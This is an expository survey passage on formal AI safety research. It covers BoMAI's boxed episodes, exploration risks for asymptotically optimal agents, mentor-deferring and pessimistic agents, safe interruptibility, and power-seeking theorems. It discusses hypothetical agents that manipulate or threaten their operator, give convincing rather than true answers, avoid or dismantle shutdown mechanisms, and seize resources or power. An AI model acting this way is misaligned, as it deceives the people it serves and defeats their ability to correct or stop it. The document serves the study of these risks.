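Wei Dai raised a problem that follows from the rule about the door. Suppose the operator asks whether some symptoms require emergency treatment, and the correct answer is yes. BoMAI earns 3.2 if it says yes after four steps, because the operator leaves, but it can earn 8 if it says no, because the operator stays. In the same discussion, Cohen acknowledged that BoMAI can do only tasks that the operator can evaluate and reward without leaving. He also agreed that the operator could end the episode by giving one reward for all of it. BoMAI would then have less reason to keep the operator in the room, but still no reason to prefer a true answer to a convincing one.

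Christiano considered this the main limitation on BoMAI's usefulness. The operator rewards answers that look good, but they may not be good. People who relied on such advice could quickly fall behind others whose AI advisers were less restricted. Another commenter predicted that owners would face pressure to remove the safety measures. Cohen replied that people would not remove them if they believed it would wipe out humanity, and that BoMAI would not add to any existing pressure.

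One answer to convincing but wrong advice is that people can correct it over time. Cohen and colleagues describe a team that discovers a mistake in one of BoMAI's proposals and returns with a better understanding of the subject. In the next episode, the team asks for the best argument that a new proposal will fail, which makes its members better judges of later proposals. Wei Dai objected that BoMAI would also choose the criticism for how convincing it sounded, so the team would need a criticism of the criticism, and so on through a rapidly growing tree of arguments.

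Cohen and colleagues later described two variants that could reduce the problem. In one, two agents in the same room argue for opposite answers to a question, and both lose if the door opens before the end. In the other, BoMAI is scored on the operator's forecast instead of receiving reward from the operator. At the end of the episode, the operator reads a description of an event and states how probable it is. The score is the logarithm of that probability if the event happens, and the logarithm of one minus that probability if it does not. If BoMAI's explanations lead the operator to raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 for an event that happens, the score improves from −0.69 to −0.11.

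The second variant needs records of what happened outside, which could give BoMAI a reason to falsify them. To prevent this, BoMAI predicts the records with a model in which they do not depend on its actions, so it does not believe it could change them. Cohen and colleagues say that without the room, this agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better predictor.

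### Inventions and power inside the room

BoMAI still has reasons to invent things. A new proof, a drug design or a clearer way of explaining a theory could raise the reward the operator gives it before the door opens. It gains nothing from a factory, a bank account or a copy of itself outside, because these could help it only after the episode.

The same limit applies to anything that takes time to develop. Suppose ordinary work in a ten-step episode gives a reward of 0.6 per step, and BoMAI could spend the first few steps writing a program that raises this to 0.9. If the program takes three steps to write, it is worthwhile, because the remaining seven yield a total of 6.3, compared with 6 from ordinary work. If it takes four, the remaining six yield only 5.4. In an episode of 1,000 steps, BoMAI would spend up to 333 steps on such a program. Longer episodes therefore allow more ambitious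 work but also give BoMAI more reason to gather whatever resources the room contains.

One of those resources is influence over the operator, who enters the rewards. Cohen and colleagues say that any power BoMAI seeks is limited to the room, which includes power over the operator. BoMAI could flatter the operator, encourage devotion or threaten to cause harm outside the room. Cohen and colleagues take threats seriously but doubt that they would be credible, because BoMAI could carry them out only through the operator. A threat could not be carried out if the operator did nothing after leaving, but the operator would have to recognise the threat and keep to that decision.

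Wei Dai was more concerned about side effects. To get high rewards, BoMAI might talk the operator into a view of the world that the operator would then want to spread. This could do lasting harm outside even though BoMAI had no interest in its effects there. Cohen replied that an outcome as surprising as extinction is unlikely when nothing is aiming for it. He suggested having a second person watch the operator and end the episode at any sign of manipulation. Wei Dai answered that repeatedly blocking one form of manipulation and trying again would make BoMAI more likely to eventually find a catastrophic one. Cohen did not accept this, and they left the question open, but he changed "benign" to "unambitious" in the title.

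The room does not restrict what people do with BoMAI's inventions either. If BoMAI designs a better battery because the operator rewards good designs, the operator's company can build the battery, sell it and buy more computers. The company would gain these resources even though BoMAI would have no interest in its growth.

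## What exploration risks, and agents that defer instead

BoMAI explores by letting a human mentor act for it. An agent without a mentor must either try things whose results it cannot foresee or give up some inventions for good. AIXI sometimes gives them up, but researchers have designed agents that never do. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that the continued exploration this requires is dangerous.

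### When AIXI stops experimenting

Cohen and colleagues give an example that amounts to a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The right lever gives 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the right lever always giving 0, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each possible starting step $i$, which is 1/4 for step 0. Its discount factor is 0.9.

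At step 0, the agent can pull the right lever once and return to the left one if it gets nothing. This plan has a value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is more than 0.5, so the experiment is worthwhile. Now suppose the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the right lever never pays rises to 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455 .$$

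This is less than 0.5, so the agent pulls the left lever. It learns nothing about the right lever that way, so it never tries it again. By the same calculation, a failure at step 9 would have been enough to make the agent abandon the right lever. If the right lever starts paying at step 1,000, the agent will earn half of what it could from then on.

The agent therefore fails a standard called asymptotic optimality. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\nu$ in the class,

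$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\big] = 0 \quad\text{with probability 1,}$$

where $V^*_\nu$ is the best achievable value after the history so far. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average of this gap over time tends to zero. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* cites a proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI does not meet the standard in all computable environments.

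The standard compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's present position, so past mistakes don't count against the agent. An agent at the bottom of a pit meets the standard if no policy could do better from there.

### What it takes to be asymptotically optimal

Occasional random experiments are not enough in the universal class. Suppose an agent experiments with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and a lever works only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. On average, the agent makes only about one experiment at those steps in its entire life, so it may never find out that the lever works.

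An agent that uses Thompson sampling explores more persistently. It draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. After the failure at step 100, each draw has a 1 in 103 chance of giving a world where the right lever gives reward later. If the agent draws the world where reward starts at step 150, and is still acting on that draw at step 150, it pulls the lever then. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the optimal value tends to zero.

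Two other designs explore as knowledge-seeking agents do. BayesExp explores whenever the expected gain in information exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Inq explores with a probability that depends on the expected gain, and it is strongly asymptotically optimal if it discounts at a constant rate.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* recommend added exploration as a remedy for bad priors, including the dogmatic prior, which predicts hell for any deviation. The agent tests that prediction by deviating, so if the hell is real, the agent ends up in it. Leike and colleagues prove that a Thompson sampler's total loss grows more slowly than time, but only in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

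### Destroyed or incapacitated

In their theorem, Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible to an agent infinitely often if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which some computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$. If this stops being true, the event becomes inaccessible.

An agent is destroyed if the event "the agent gets destroyed" happens, and incapacitated if that event becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" open. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that later percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions. They chose the word "incapacitated" because a capable agent in the real world nearly always has some means of destroying itself. Mental hospitals, for example, have to worry even about pens. The word doesn't suit a chess program,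 which could never destroy itself.

The theorem also assumes that, in the true environment, the agent's value never approaches 1, which would mean receiving almost the maximum reward forever. This assumption, called No Heaven, still allows the agent to receive a reward of 1 at infinitely many steps.

Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, so the agent is certain to end up destroyed or incapacitated. For a weakly optimal agent, every event either happens or stops being accessible at a positive fraction of steps.

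The proof shows that the agent has to try everything, over and over:

- Suppose the agent keeps returning to a cliff but jumps only three times in its life.
- Some computable environment is identical to the true one until the fourth jump and pays 1 forever afterwards.
- The agent receives the same percepts in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second one, a fourth jump would always be worth 1, while the agent's actual value stays below 1. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal.
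- An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore jump infinitely often if it can. If each jump destroys it with probability at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $n$ jumps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to zero.

With a constant risk of 1% per experiment, an agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 experiments and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. If the risk shrank fast enough, for example to 1%/$n^2$ on the $n$th experiment, the agent would have about a 98% chance of surviving an infinite series. An asymptotically optimal agent cannot rely on the risk shrinking this way, because it has to keep repeating plans whose risk stays above $\varepsilon$ for as long as they are available.

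The proof reverses the logic of the dogmatic prior, because an imagined heaven, however improbable, makes the agent try again. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he could not settle the question.

The theorem has two limits when applied to real agents. It gives no timescale, and the dangerous experiments may become extremely rare. It also relies on the No Heaven assumption, which excludes worlds where an agent can secure the maximum reward forever, for example with a delusion box that nobody can remove. An agent in such a world could stop exploring and stay with the box. But Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even when permanent maximum reward is available, so they face the same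 outcome with or without the assumption.

The theorem covers every event, including "the agent disables its off switch" and "the agent takes over a power station". An asymptotically optimal agent will eventually do each of these or lose the ability to, whatever it is rewarded for. It would try taking over the power station as an experiment and keep it only if that seemed to bring more reward.

### Letting a mentor explore

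Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. The mentor need not be an expert, but the designers must trust them to avoid disasters, as they might trust a pilot to fly a plane. Like BoMAI, Mentee is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from the mentor. Unlike BoMAI, it plans with all its models at once and has no episodes to limit how far ahead it plans.

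If Mentee's planning horizon does not grow without limit, its probability of deferring provably tends to zero and its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. These results do not show that Mentee is safe overall. It could generalise badly from what it has seen and enter a trap while simply trying to collect reward.

One experiment tested simplified agents in a maze of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee's average reward was higher than that of its mentor, BayesExp, Inq or a Thompson sampler, and it deferred at about 7% of steps. The comparison with the last three agents mostly shows the value of the mentor's information, which those agents did not have.

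### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses the danger that Mentee leaves open. Its agent takes its world-models in order of current weight, highest first, until their combined weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$ that the designer sets. It then chooses the plan whose worst-case expected reward across those models is highest.

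Suppose a factory agent can continue with its present process or try a new one.

| World-model | Weight | Value of present process | Value of new process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 |

AIXI would average over the four models and value the new process at about 0.79, so it would switch. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic agent considers A, B and C. The new process is worth only 0.1 in the worst of them, so the agent keeps the old one. With $\beta = 0.85$, it considers only A and B, so it switches.

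Such an agent would rarely try anything new on its own, so it also has a mentor. At each step, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if this exceeds the worst-case value of its own best plan by more than a random margin. In the example with $\beta = 0.95$, suppose it draws world A and a mentor who would use the new process. The mentor's value is then 0.4 higher than the plan's worst-case value. If the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers with probability 20%. It also defers whenever all its own plans have a worst-case value of 0.

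Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring tends to zero. Both results, like the corresponding ones about Mentee, hold only in the limit.

### The guarantee about unprecedented events

The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action, within limits on time and memory that the designer chooses. Let $w(\mu)$ be the prior weight of the true environment $\mu$. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

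$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)} .$$

The constant $c_E$ is the prior weight of an environment $\mu_E$ divided by that of the true environment $\mu$. The environment $\mu_E$ is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives reward 0 forever afterwards. As long as $E$ has not happened, both environments give every percept the same probability, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays at $c_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ is always among the models the agent considers. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either finds a better action or defers.

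This uses the same kind of hell as the dogmatic prior, but when the pessimistic agent finds no acceptable plan, it hands control to its mentor instead of acting against its dogma.

The theorem's main attraction is that designers do not have to describe the catastrophe they fear. But they must choose $\beta$, and the right value depends on how complex the catastrophe is to describe. If $w(\mu)$ is $2^{-100}$ and $c_E$ is $2^{-20}$, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be within about $7.5 \times 10^{-39}$ of 1. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could first control the agent for a long time, until the true environment has a much larger weight. If that weight rose to 1/2, $\beta$ would need to be within about five billionths of 1. But longer training doesn't change $c_E$, so an event that takes many more bits to describe still needs a $\beta$ much closer to 1.

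The guarantee also assumes that the mentor will not cause the catastrophe. If the mentor does cause it while acting for the agent, this does not contradict the theorem.

### What caution costs in inventions

The theorem applies to both disasters and breakthroughs. The first use of a vaccine is as unprecedented as the first explosion at a factory. In the earlier keyboard example, an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unknown 20-bit catastrophe would probably also refuse to type the 19-bit sequence that might start a useful machine until its mentor had typed it. Even then, a slightly longer model could predict disaster on the second use, so the agent might wait for several demonstrations.

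The agent can still improve on things the mentor already does. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. They prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever $\beta$ is. They also argue informally that people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and that an agent with $\beta = 0.99$ could exploit these. It could make useful discoveries, such as a better schedule for existing machines, but it is less likely to develop a machine whose first test might go wrong.

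### Whether caution limits resources

On instrumental convergence, Cohen and Hutter conclude that, with the same high probability as in the safety theorem, an event that has never happened has no instrumental use for the agent, because every plan that includes it has a worst-case value of 0 from that point on. If the agent has never controlled a bank account, it has no reason to get control of one, however much the money might help.

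This limits how far the agent goes beyond precedent but does not remove its motive to acquire things. If the mentor regularly buys computers, the agent may buy them too. "Owning more than 1,000 computers" is a simple event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent whose mentor has never owned that many would probably stop at 1,000. The limit is much looser if the mentor builds up a large company.

Pessimism may also stop the agent from covering the camera that reads its reward. As long as the agent considers a model in which reward comes from people's satisfaction, covering the camera has a low worst-case value, because it would not satisfy anyone. Cohen and Hutter present this only as an informal argument and warn that reassuring arguments need more rigour than worrying ones.

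*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies pessimism to a common training method that penalises an agent for choosing actions a trusted person would rarely choose. In practice, the penalty relies on a learned imitation of that person, which may give too much probability to something the person would never do. A pessimistic imitator is very unlikely to give any action more probability than the person would. It can do this by giving each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator uses 0.6 and 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that it asks for help instead of acting. The paper acknowledges that this continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback.

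### Interruptions that the agent does not learn to avoid

A mentor acts when the agent asks for help, while an operator with a stop button can act without being asked. But the agent may then learn to avoid being stopped. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) treats preventing this as part of corrigibility, the problem of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes.

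*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and takes it indoors, so it earns nothing. If walking outside takes no time, outdoor work earns an average of 0.5. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to carry boxes in.

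Their solution is to make the interruption part of the agent's policy, not part of its environment. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ is the policy the operator imposes, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff, the agent acts according to

$$\theta_t I(h_{<t})\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}} + \big(1-\theta_t I(h_{<t})\big)\,\pi .$$

Here $I$ is 1 when the operator presses the button and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the press takes effect. The history then looks as if going indoors were the robot's own decision, so the robot does not learn that outdoor work yields low reward.

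An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still becomes asymptotically optimal on the histories that interruptions produce, even as $\theta_t$ rises to 1. Optimal here means best for an agent that nobody will interrupt again. An agent that maximises its reward while accounting for future interruptions does not qualify in general, because it may avoid situations in which people interrupt it.

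AIXI is a poor candidate for safe interruptibility because it isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau and Armstrong instead use an agent that Tor Lattimore and Hutter designed in 2011 for all deterministic computable environments. The agent follows the best policy for the first environment on a fixed list that is consistent with its history, and it sometimes acts at random for a while. They prove that a slightly modified version is safely interruptible in the weak, average sense across the entire class.

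The proof first shows that the agent eventually settles on a single environment, because it moves down the list only when its history rules out an environment, and it can never rule out the true one. If the policy for the environment it settles on stayed clearly worse than the best policy, a long enough run of random actions would eventually expose the mistake. Some of these runs have to escape interruption, so $\theta_t$ must rise slowly. The theorem uses $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\log(t+1)$. With natural logarithms, a press of the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether $\theta_t$ can rise faster.

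The random runs also expose the agent to the danger that Cohen and colleagues describe. Their proof requires only an environment that copies the true one and then gives the maximum reward. Such an environment is deterministic if the true one is, so the proof seems to apply to this agent too, and the operator can't be sure of stopping every dangerous experiment.

Orseau and Armstrong offer their result as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would necessarily resist shutdown. It shows that an agent can learn to act well in a very large class of worlds without learning to avoid the button. But it doesn't make the agent want to be interrupted or give it any reason to keep the button working. The agent plans as if nobody will press the button again, so if the button's casing contained copper it could use, it might dismantle the button. If an operator cut the power instead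 of using the button, the agent would treat that as part of the environment and could learn to prevent it.

The agent may also acquire resources whenever doing so would raise its reward if nobody interrupted it. The button lets the operator stop a particular purchase without teaching the agent to hide the next one, but it does not reduce the agent's incentive to acquire resources. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have chosen the right reward function. They leave for later work the case of an agent that knows it will be stopped at 2 a.m. every night and should finish or secure its work beforehand.

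## Whether theorems on power and resources hold when histories are the states

Whether an interruptible agent, BoMAI or a pessimistic agent gathers resources depends on its design. Instrumental convergence is a broader claim about agents with very different goals, and several researchers have tried to prove versions of it. Their proofs compare the futures open to an agent, so they start from a finite list of states, outcomes or regions. Histories also form a fixed list, but whether the theorems hold for them depends on which histories can differ in value under the agent's goals.

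### Counting reward functions in a finite world

Suppose an agent can switch itself off, or stay on and settle permanently in room A or room B. The rewards for these three end states are 10, 5 and 0, in some order. Staying on is the best choice in four of the six possible orders, and switching off is best in the other two.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general result of this kind for finite MDPs in which rewards depend only on the state. They consider every way of redistributing a reward function's values among the states. They define a future as a record of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose the futures that can follow action $a$ include a copy, with the states relabelled, of those that can follow action $b$, and the agent cannot reach either set of futures in any other way. Then, for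 every initial reward function and every discount factor, at least as many of the redistributed functions make $a$ optimal as make $b$ optimal.

The proof pairs each reward function that makes $b$ strictly better with one that makes $a$ strictly better, by swapping the rewards of the states that follow $b$ with those of their copies after $a$. No two functions have the same partner, so the functions that make $b$ strictly better cannot outnumber those that make $a$ strictly better.

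Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as the average reward per step that the agent could earn from there onwards, over a range of possible reward functions $R$:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can achieve. The definition subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over being in its present state. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can move immediately to the better of two states and stay there, the power of its present state is 2/3. With three states to choose from, it is 3/4.

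Another theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. For any given state, most reward functions do not lead such an agent to stay there forever. These agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown, because an agent that has been shut down cannot leave that state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who moves towards a ghost reaches one "game over" state, while a player who moves away can still reach thousands of other final situations. Most ways of assigning rewards to these situations make it better to avoid the ghost, although few resemble the game's actual score.

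This theorem is about keeping options open, which is not always the same as acquiring things. By similar reasoning, Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase, because breaking it would reduce the robot's options. An optimal agent also does not always head for the state with the most power. In one small environment they construct, going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with power 2/3, but going north is optimal with probability only 1/3. They conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and they caution that most real tasks are only partly observable.

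### Agents that fall short of the optimum

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. It covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes $A$ to outcomes $B$ if a setting that leads to $A$ can be rearranged into one that leads to $B$. If each setting that leads to $A$ has $n$ rearrangements that lead to $B$, and no two settings share any of them, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to $B$ as to $A$.

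A retargetable procedure need not be intelligent. In one of their examples, the procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses $A$ if the number is 1 and $B$ otherwise, so five times as many settings lead to $B$ as to $A$. A procedure that always chooses $A$ is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple full of traps. Suppose the reward depends only on what the screen shows after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room, so an optimal player leaves it under most reward functions. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to learn to leave the room. Changing its reward could not make it leave, so it was not retargetable in this sense. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable and therefore more likely to seek power.

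In the same game, whether most reward functions lead the player to survive depends on what the rewards are assigned to. The player has five first actions, and Turner and Tadepalli imagine that every action except "down" leads to death. If the rewards are assigned to the final screens, most reward functions lead the player to choose "down" and survive. If they are assigned to the first actions, "down" has the highest reward in only one case out of five, so most reward functions lead the player to choose an action that kills it. Histories contain both actions and their results, so an agent whose states are histories could have either kind of goal.

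### The same choice with two kinds of goal

In the following illustration, an agent first chooses to stop, wait or invent, and then presses one of four keys. After stopping, all four keys produce the same percept. After waiting, they produce two different percepts, and after inventing they produce four. The agent knows all this, and the first percept shows which move it made.

A goal here is a ranking of complete histories, and every ranking is equally likely. There are seven outcomes to rank if the ranking depends only on the percepts, and twelve if it also depends on the actions, because different keypresses make different histories even when the percepts are the same.

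| First move | Percept histories | Chance that the best one follows this move | Action-percept histories | Chance that the best one follows this move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1/7 | 4 | 1/3 |
| Wait | 2 | 2/7 | 4 | 1/3 |
| Invent | 4 | 4/7 | 4 | 1/3 |

Longer histories make the contrast greater. If the agent presses ten keys instead of one, and the number of possible percepts at each press stays the same, inventing leads to 1,048,576 percept histories, waiting to 1,024 and stopping to one. The probability that the best percept history follows stopping is then about one in a million. For goals over actions and percepts together, the probability is still 1/3.

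The theorem of Turner and colleagues still applies in the second case, because histories of a fixed length in a deterministic world form a finite MDP shaped like a tree. But each first move leads to a branch with the same shape, so each branch contains a relabelled copy of the others and the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of them.

Stopping would be a partial exception if it ended the history, as it does if missing probability is interpreted as death. One history would then follow stopping and four would follow each of the other moves, so the best history would follow stopping with probability 1/9. An agent with a random goal would still tend to stay alive, but it would have no more reason to invent than to wait.

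### Which goals should count

When goals are defined over complete histories, every policy in a deterministic world has a goal that gives 1 to the history the policy produces and 0 to all others. Every behaviour is therefore optimal for some goal, including pressing the same key forever. If all such goals are equally likely, knowing that an agent pursues its goal perfectly doesn't help predict what it will do.

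This is a good reason to leave most of these goals out. People usually build machines for their effects. Someone who buys a cleaning robot wants a clean floor and does not care which motor commands produce it. Goals over percepts fit this case better because, under them, two sequences of commands are equally good if the results look the same.

But leaving out every goal that mentions actions would also exclude some that designers want. One such goal gives 0 to any history in which the agent disables its off switch, and otherwise scores the floor. If disabling the switch has no visible effect until somebody presses it, a goal over percepts could not penalise the act when it happens. The goal over actions is simple to state and removes the reason to disable the switch in that way. An argument limited to goals over percepts therefore excludes one of the remedies from the start.

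Goals over a modeller's list of states give a third answer. Suppose the list contains only "off", "idle" and "inventing". Each first move then leads to the best state with probability 1/3. After the invention, the modeller replaces "inventing" with the four products that the keys can order. Inventing now leads to the best state with probability 4/6, and stopping with probability 1/6. The agent's situation was the same all along, but the old list omitted the options that made inventing attractive. Percept histories avoid this problem because they include the four products from the start.

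When chance is involved, the number of options an agent can choose from is more informative than the number of percept histories. Suppose that after waiting, the keys do nothing and a screen shows one of 1,000 random patterns. Waiting then leads to 1,000 histories, but the agent cannot choose among them. If each history has a random utility between 0 and 1, waiting has an expected utility of about 0.5, the average over the 1,000 histories. Inventing lets the agent choose the best of four histories, which has a utility above 0.5 with probability 15/16.

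If histories have no length limit, inventing and waiting both lead to infinitely many percept histories. The two sets can be matched one to one, so each contains a relabelled copy of the other and a count no longer favours either. If the count stops after one key, inventing leads to twice as many histories as waiting, and after ten keys, 1,024 times as many. Any figure for how strongly random goals favour inventing over waiting therefore depends on where the count stops, unless something else, such as discounting, determines how much later differences matter.

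### Why AIXI does not fit either case

AIXI always maximises expected reward, which it receives as part of its percepts, so its goal is not drawn at random. Swapping the utilities of two percept histories would produce a different agent. The environment can vary, and it determines which actions lead to reward, so the closest counterpart to a random goal is a random environment.

The difference matters because AIXI does not know which environment it is in. Suppose exactly one of the seven outcomes in the illustration carries a reward of 1, and each is equally likely to be that outcome. An agent that knows which outcome carries the reward will begin by inventing with probability 4/7. AIXI does not know, and any plan it makes can reach only one outcome. Stopping has a 1/7 chance of earning the reward, and so does inventing and then pressing a particular key, so AIXI is indifferent between them.

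Now suppose that after the first move, a display shows which outcome is rewarded. Inventing is worth 4/7, because AIXI can choose the right key whenever the reward is in that branch. Waiting is worth 2/7 and stopping 1/7. More options help AIXI here only because it expects to learn which outcome is rewarded before choosing among them.

The universal prior also need not give the seven environments equal weight. If the program that rewards stopping is three bits shorter than each of the others, it has eight times the weight of each. With the display, stopping is then worth 4/7, inventing 2/7 and waiting 1/7, so a three-bit difference moves stopping from last place to first. Another universal machine could favour inventing just as strongly, and the dogmatic prior is an extreme case of this dependence on the choice of machine.

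Simplicity weights can completely cancel the advantage of leading to more outcomes. In the version with ten keys, picking out one of the 1,048,576 outcomes of inventing takes 20 bits, and picking out one of the 1,024 outcomes of waiting takes ten. If an environment's program needs this many extra bits to specify which outcome it rewards, each environment that rewards an outcome of inventing has $2^{-20}$ times the weight of the one that rewards stopping. All the environments that reward inventing then have the same total weight as the one that rewards stopping, and so do the 1,024 that reward waiting. Each first move is therefore worth 1/3, even with the display. The cancellation would not be exact in a real universal prior, because programs that reward patterned sequences would be shorter and programs can share parts.

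These are prior weights, and experience can soon matter more. An AIXI that has often seen machinery increase its reward will give more weight to environments in which the next machine also increases it. Its reason to acquire machinery then comes from what it has learned about this world, regardless of what proportion of conceivable goals machinery would serve.

None of the theorems here concerns the universal mixture. Turner and colleagues assume finitely many states. Turner and Tadepalli's main theorem does not assume a finite environment, but they acknowledge that they do not see how to apply it to partially observable decision processes with infinitely many states. The universal class contains such processes. A theorem for AIXI would have to compare expected rewards under $\xi$, and the illustration suggests that it would need assumptions about the prior and about what the agent expects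 to learn.

Random goals would also have to be bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) proves that, under certain assumptions, an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined for an agent whose hypotheses include all computable functions. The paper concedes that one of these assumptions may not be plausible. The problem arises because a short program can describe an enormous number. Adding ten bits to a hypothesis divides its weight by 1,024 but can multiply the utility it predicts by far more, so the sum over hypotheses may not converge. AIXI does not have this problem because its rewards have an upper limit.

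### Regions that an agent does not care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) prove results about resources without drawing goals at random. They divide the universe into finitely many regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region, and the resources it has assigned to a region determine which actions are available there. Actions can consume or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for each region's final state, and the agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility.

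The resources can be materials, energy or technology. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent a machine as a resource that makes certain actions possible, and space travel as something the agent must obtain before its actions can affect distant regions.

A plan for one region is a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and also produces new ones. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually return the energy used to build them. If the agent is indifferent to a region and has a cheap lunch available there that does not interfere with its other plans, at least one optimal strategy takes resources from that region. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes them.

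A third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. Suppose its best result elsewhere is worth 10 without the region's resources and 14 with them. If the region's best state is worth 3 more to the agent than its worst state, every optimal strategy still takes resources there. If it is worth 5 more, the theorem no longer applies, and the outcome depends on how much damage taking the resources would do.

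Their toy model, the Bit Universe, shows why caring about a region may not protect it. Each region is a row of zeros and ones. The agent can burn any bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1, and its goal is to have as many ones as possible. Suppose people live in a region that contains 1010 and want to keep it that way, while another region contains 0000.

| Value of each 1 in the people's region | People's region afterwards | Other region afterwards |
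|---|---|---|
| 0 | All four bits burned | 1111 |
| 1/4 | All four bits burned | 1111 |
| 2 | 1111 | Three bits burned, the fourth set to 1 |

Each 1 in the other region is worth 1. If the agent gives the people's region little or no weight, it burns everything there. If it gives the region a lot of weight, it rearranges the region to suit its own goal. The pattern the people wanted does not survive in any of these cases.

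Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who expect powerful machines to leave humanity alone because there is more energy elsewhere. The agent can take energy from both places, unless taking it from the inhabited region uses more resources than it yields. They consider this unlikely on Earth, where sunlight alone supplies about ten million joules per square metre per day. Their agent also trades with people, but only as long as trade brings it more than force would. This assumes that force is available and that nobody can make it require a lot of resources.

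### Regions inside a history

The three theorems require the modeller to list the regions, resources and available actions in advance. An agent that invents a new way of extracting energy fits the model only if that technology was already on the list. AIXI's histories have no regions, just one stream of actions and percepts. A new resource would appear there only as a change in what existing actions can do. For example, an agent that types an order for steel gets the steel if it has money and an error message if it doesn't.

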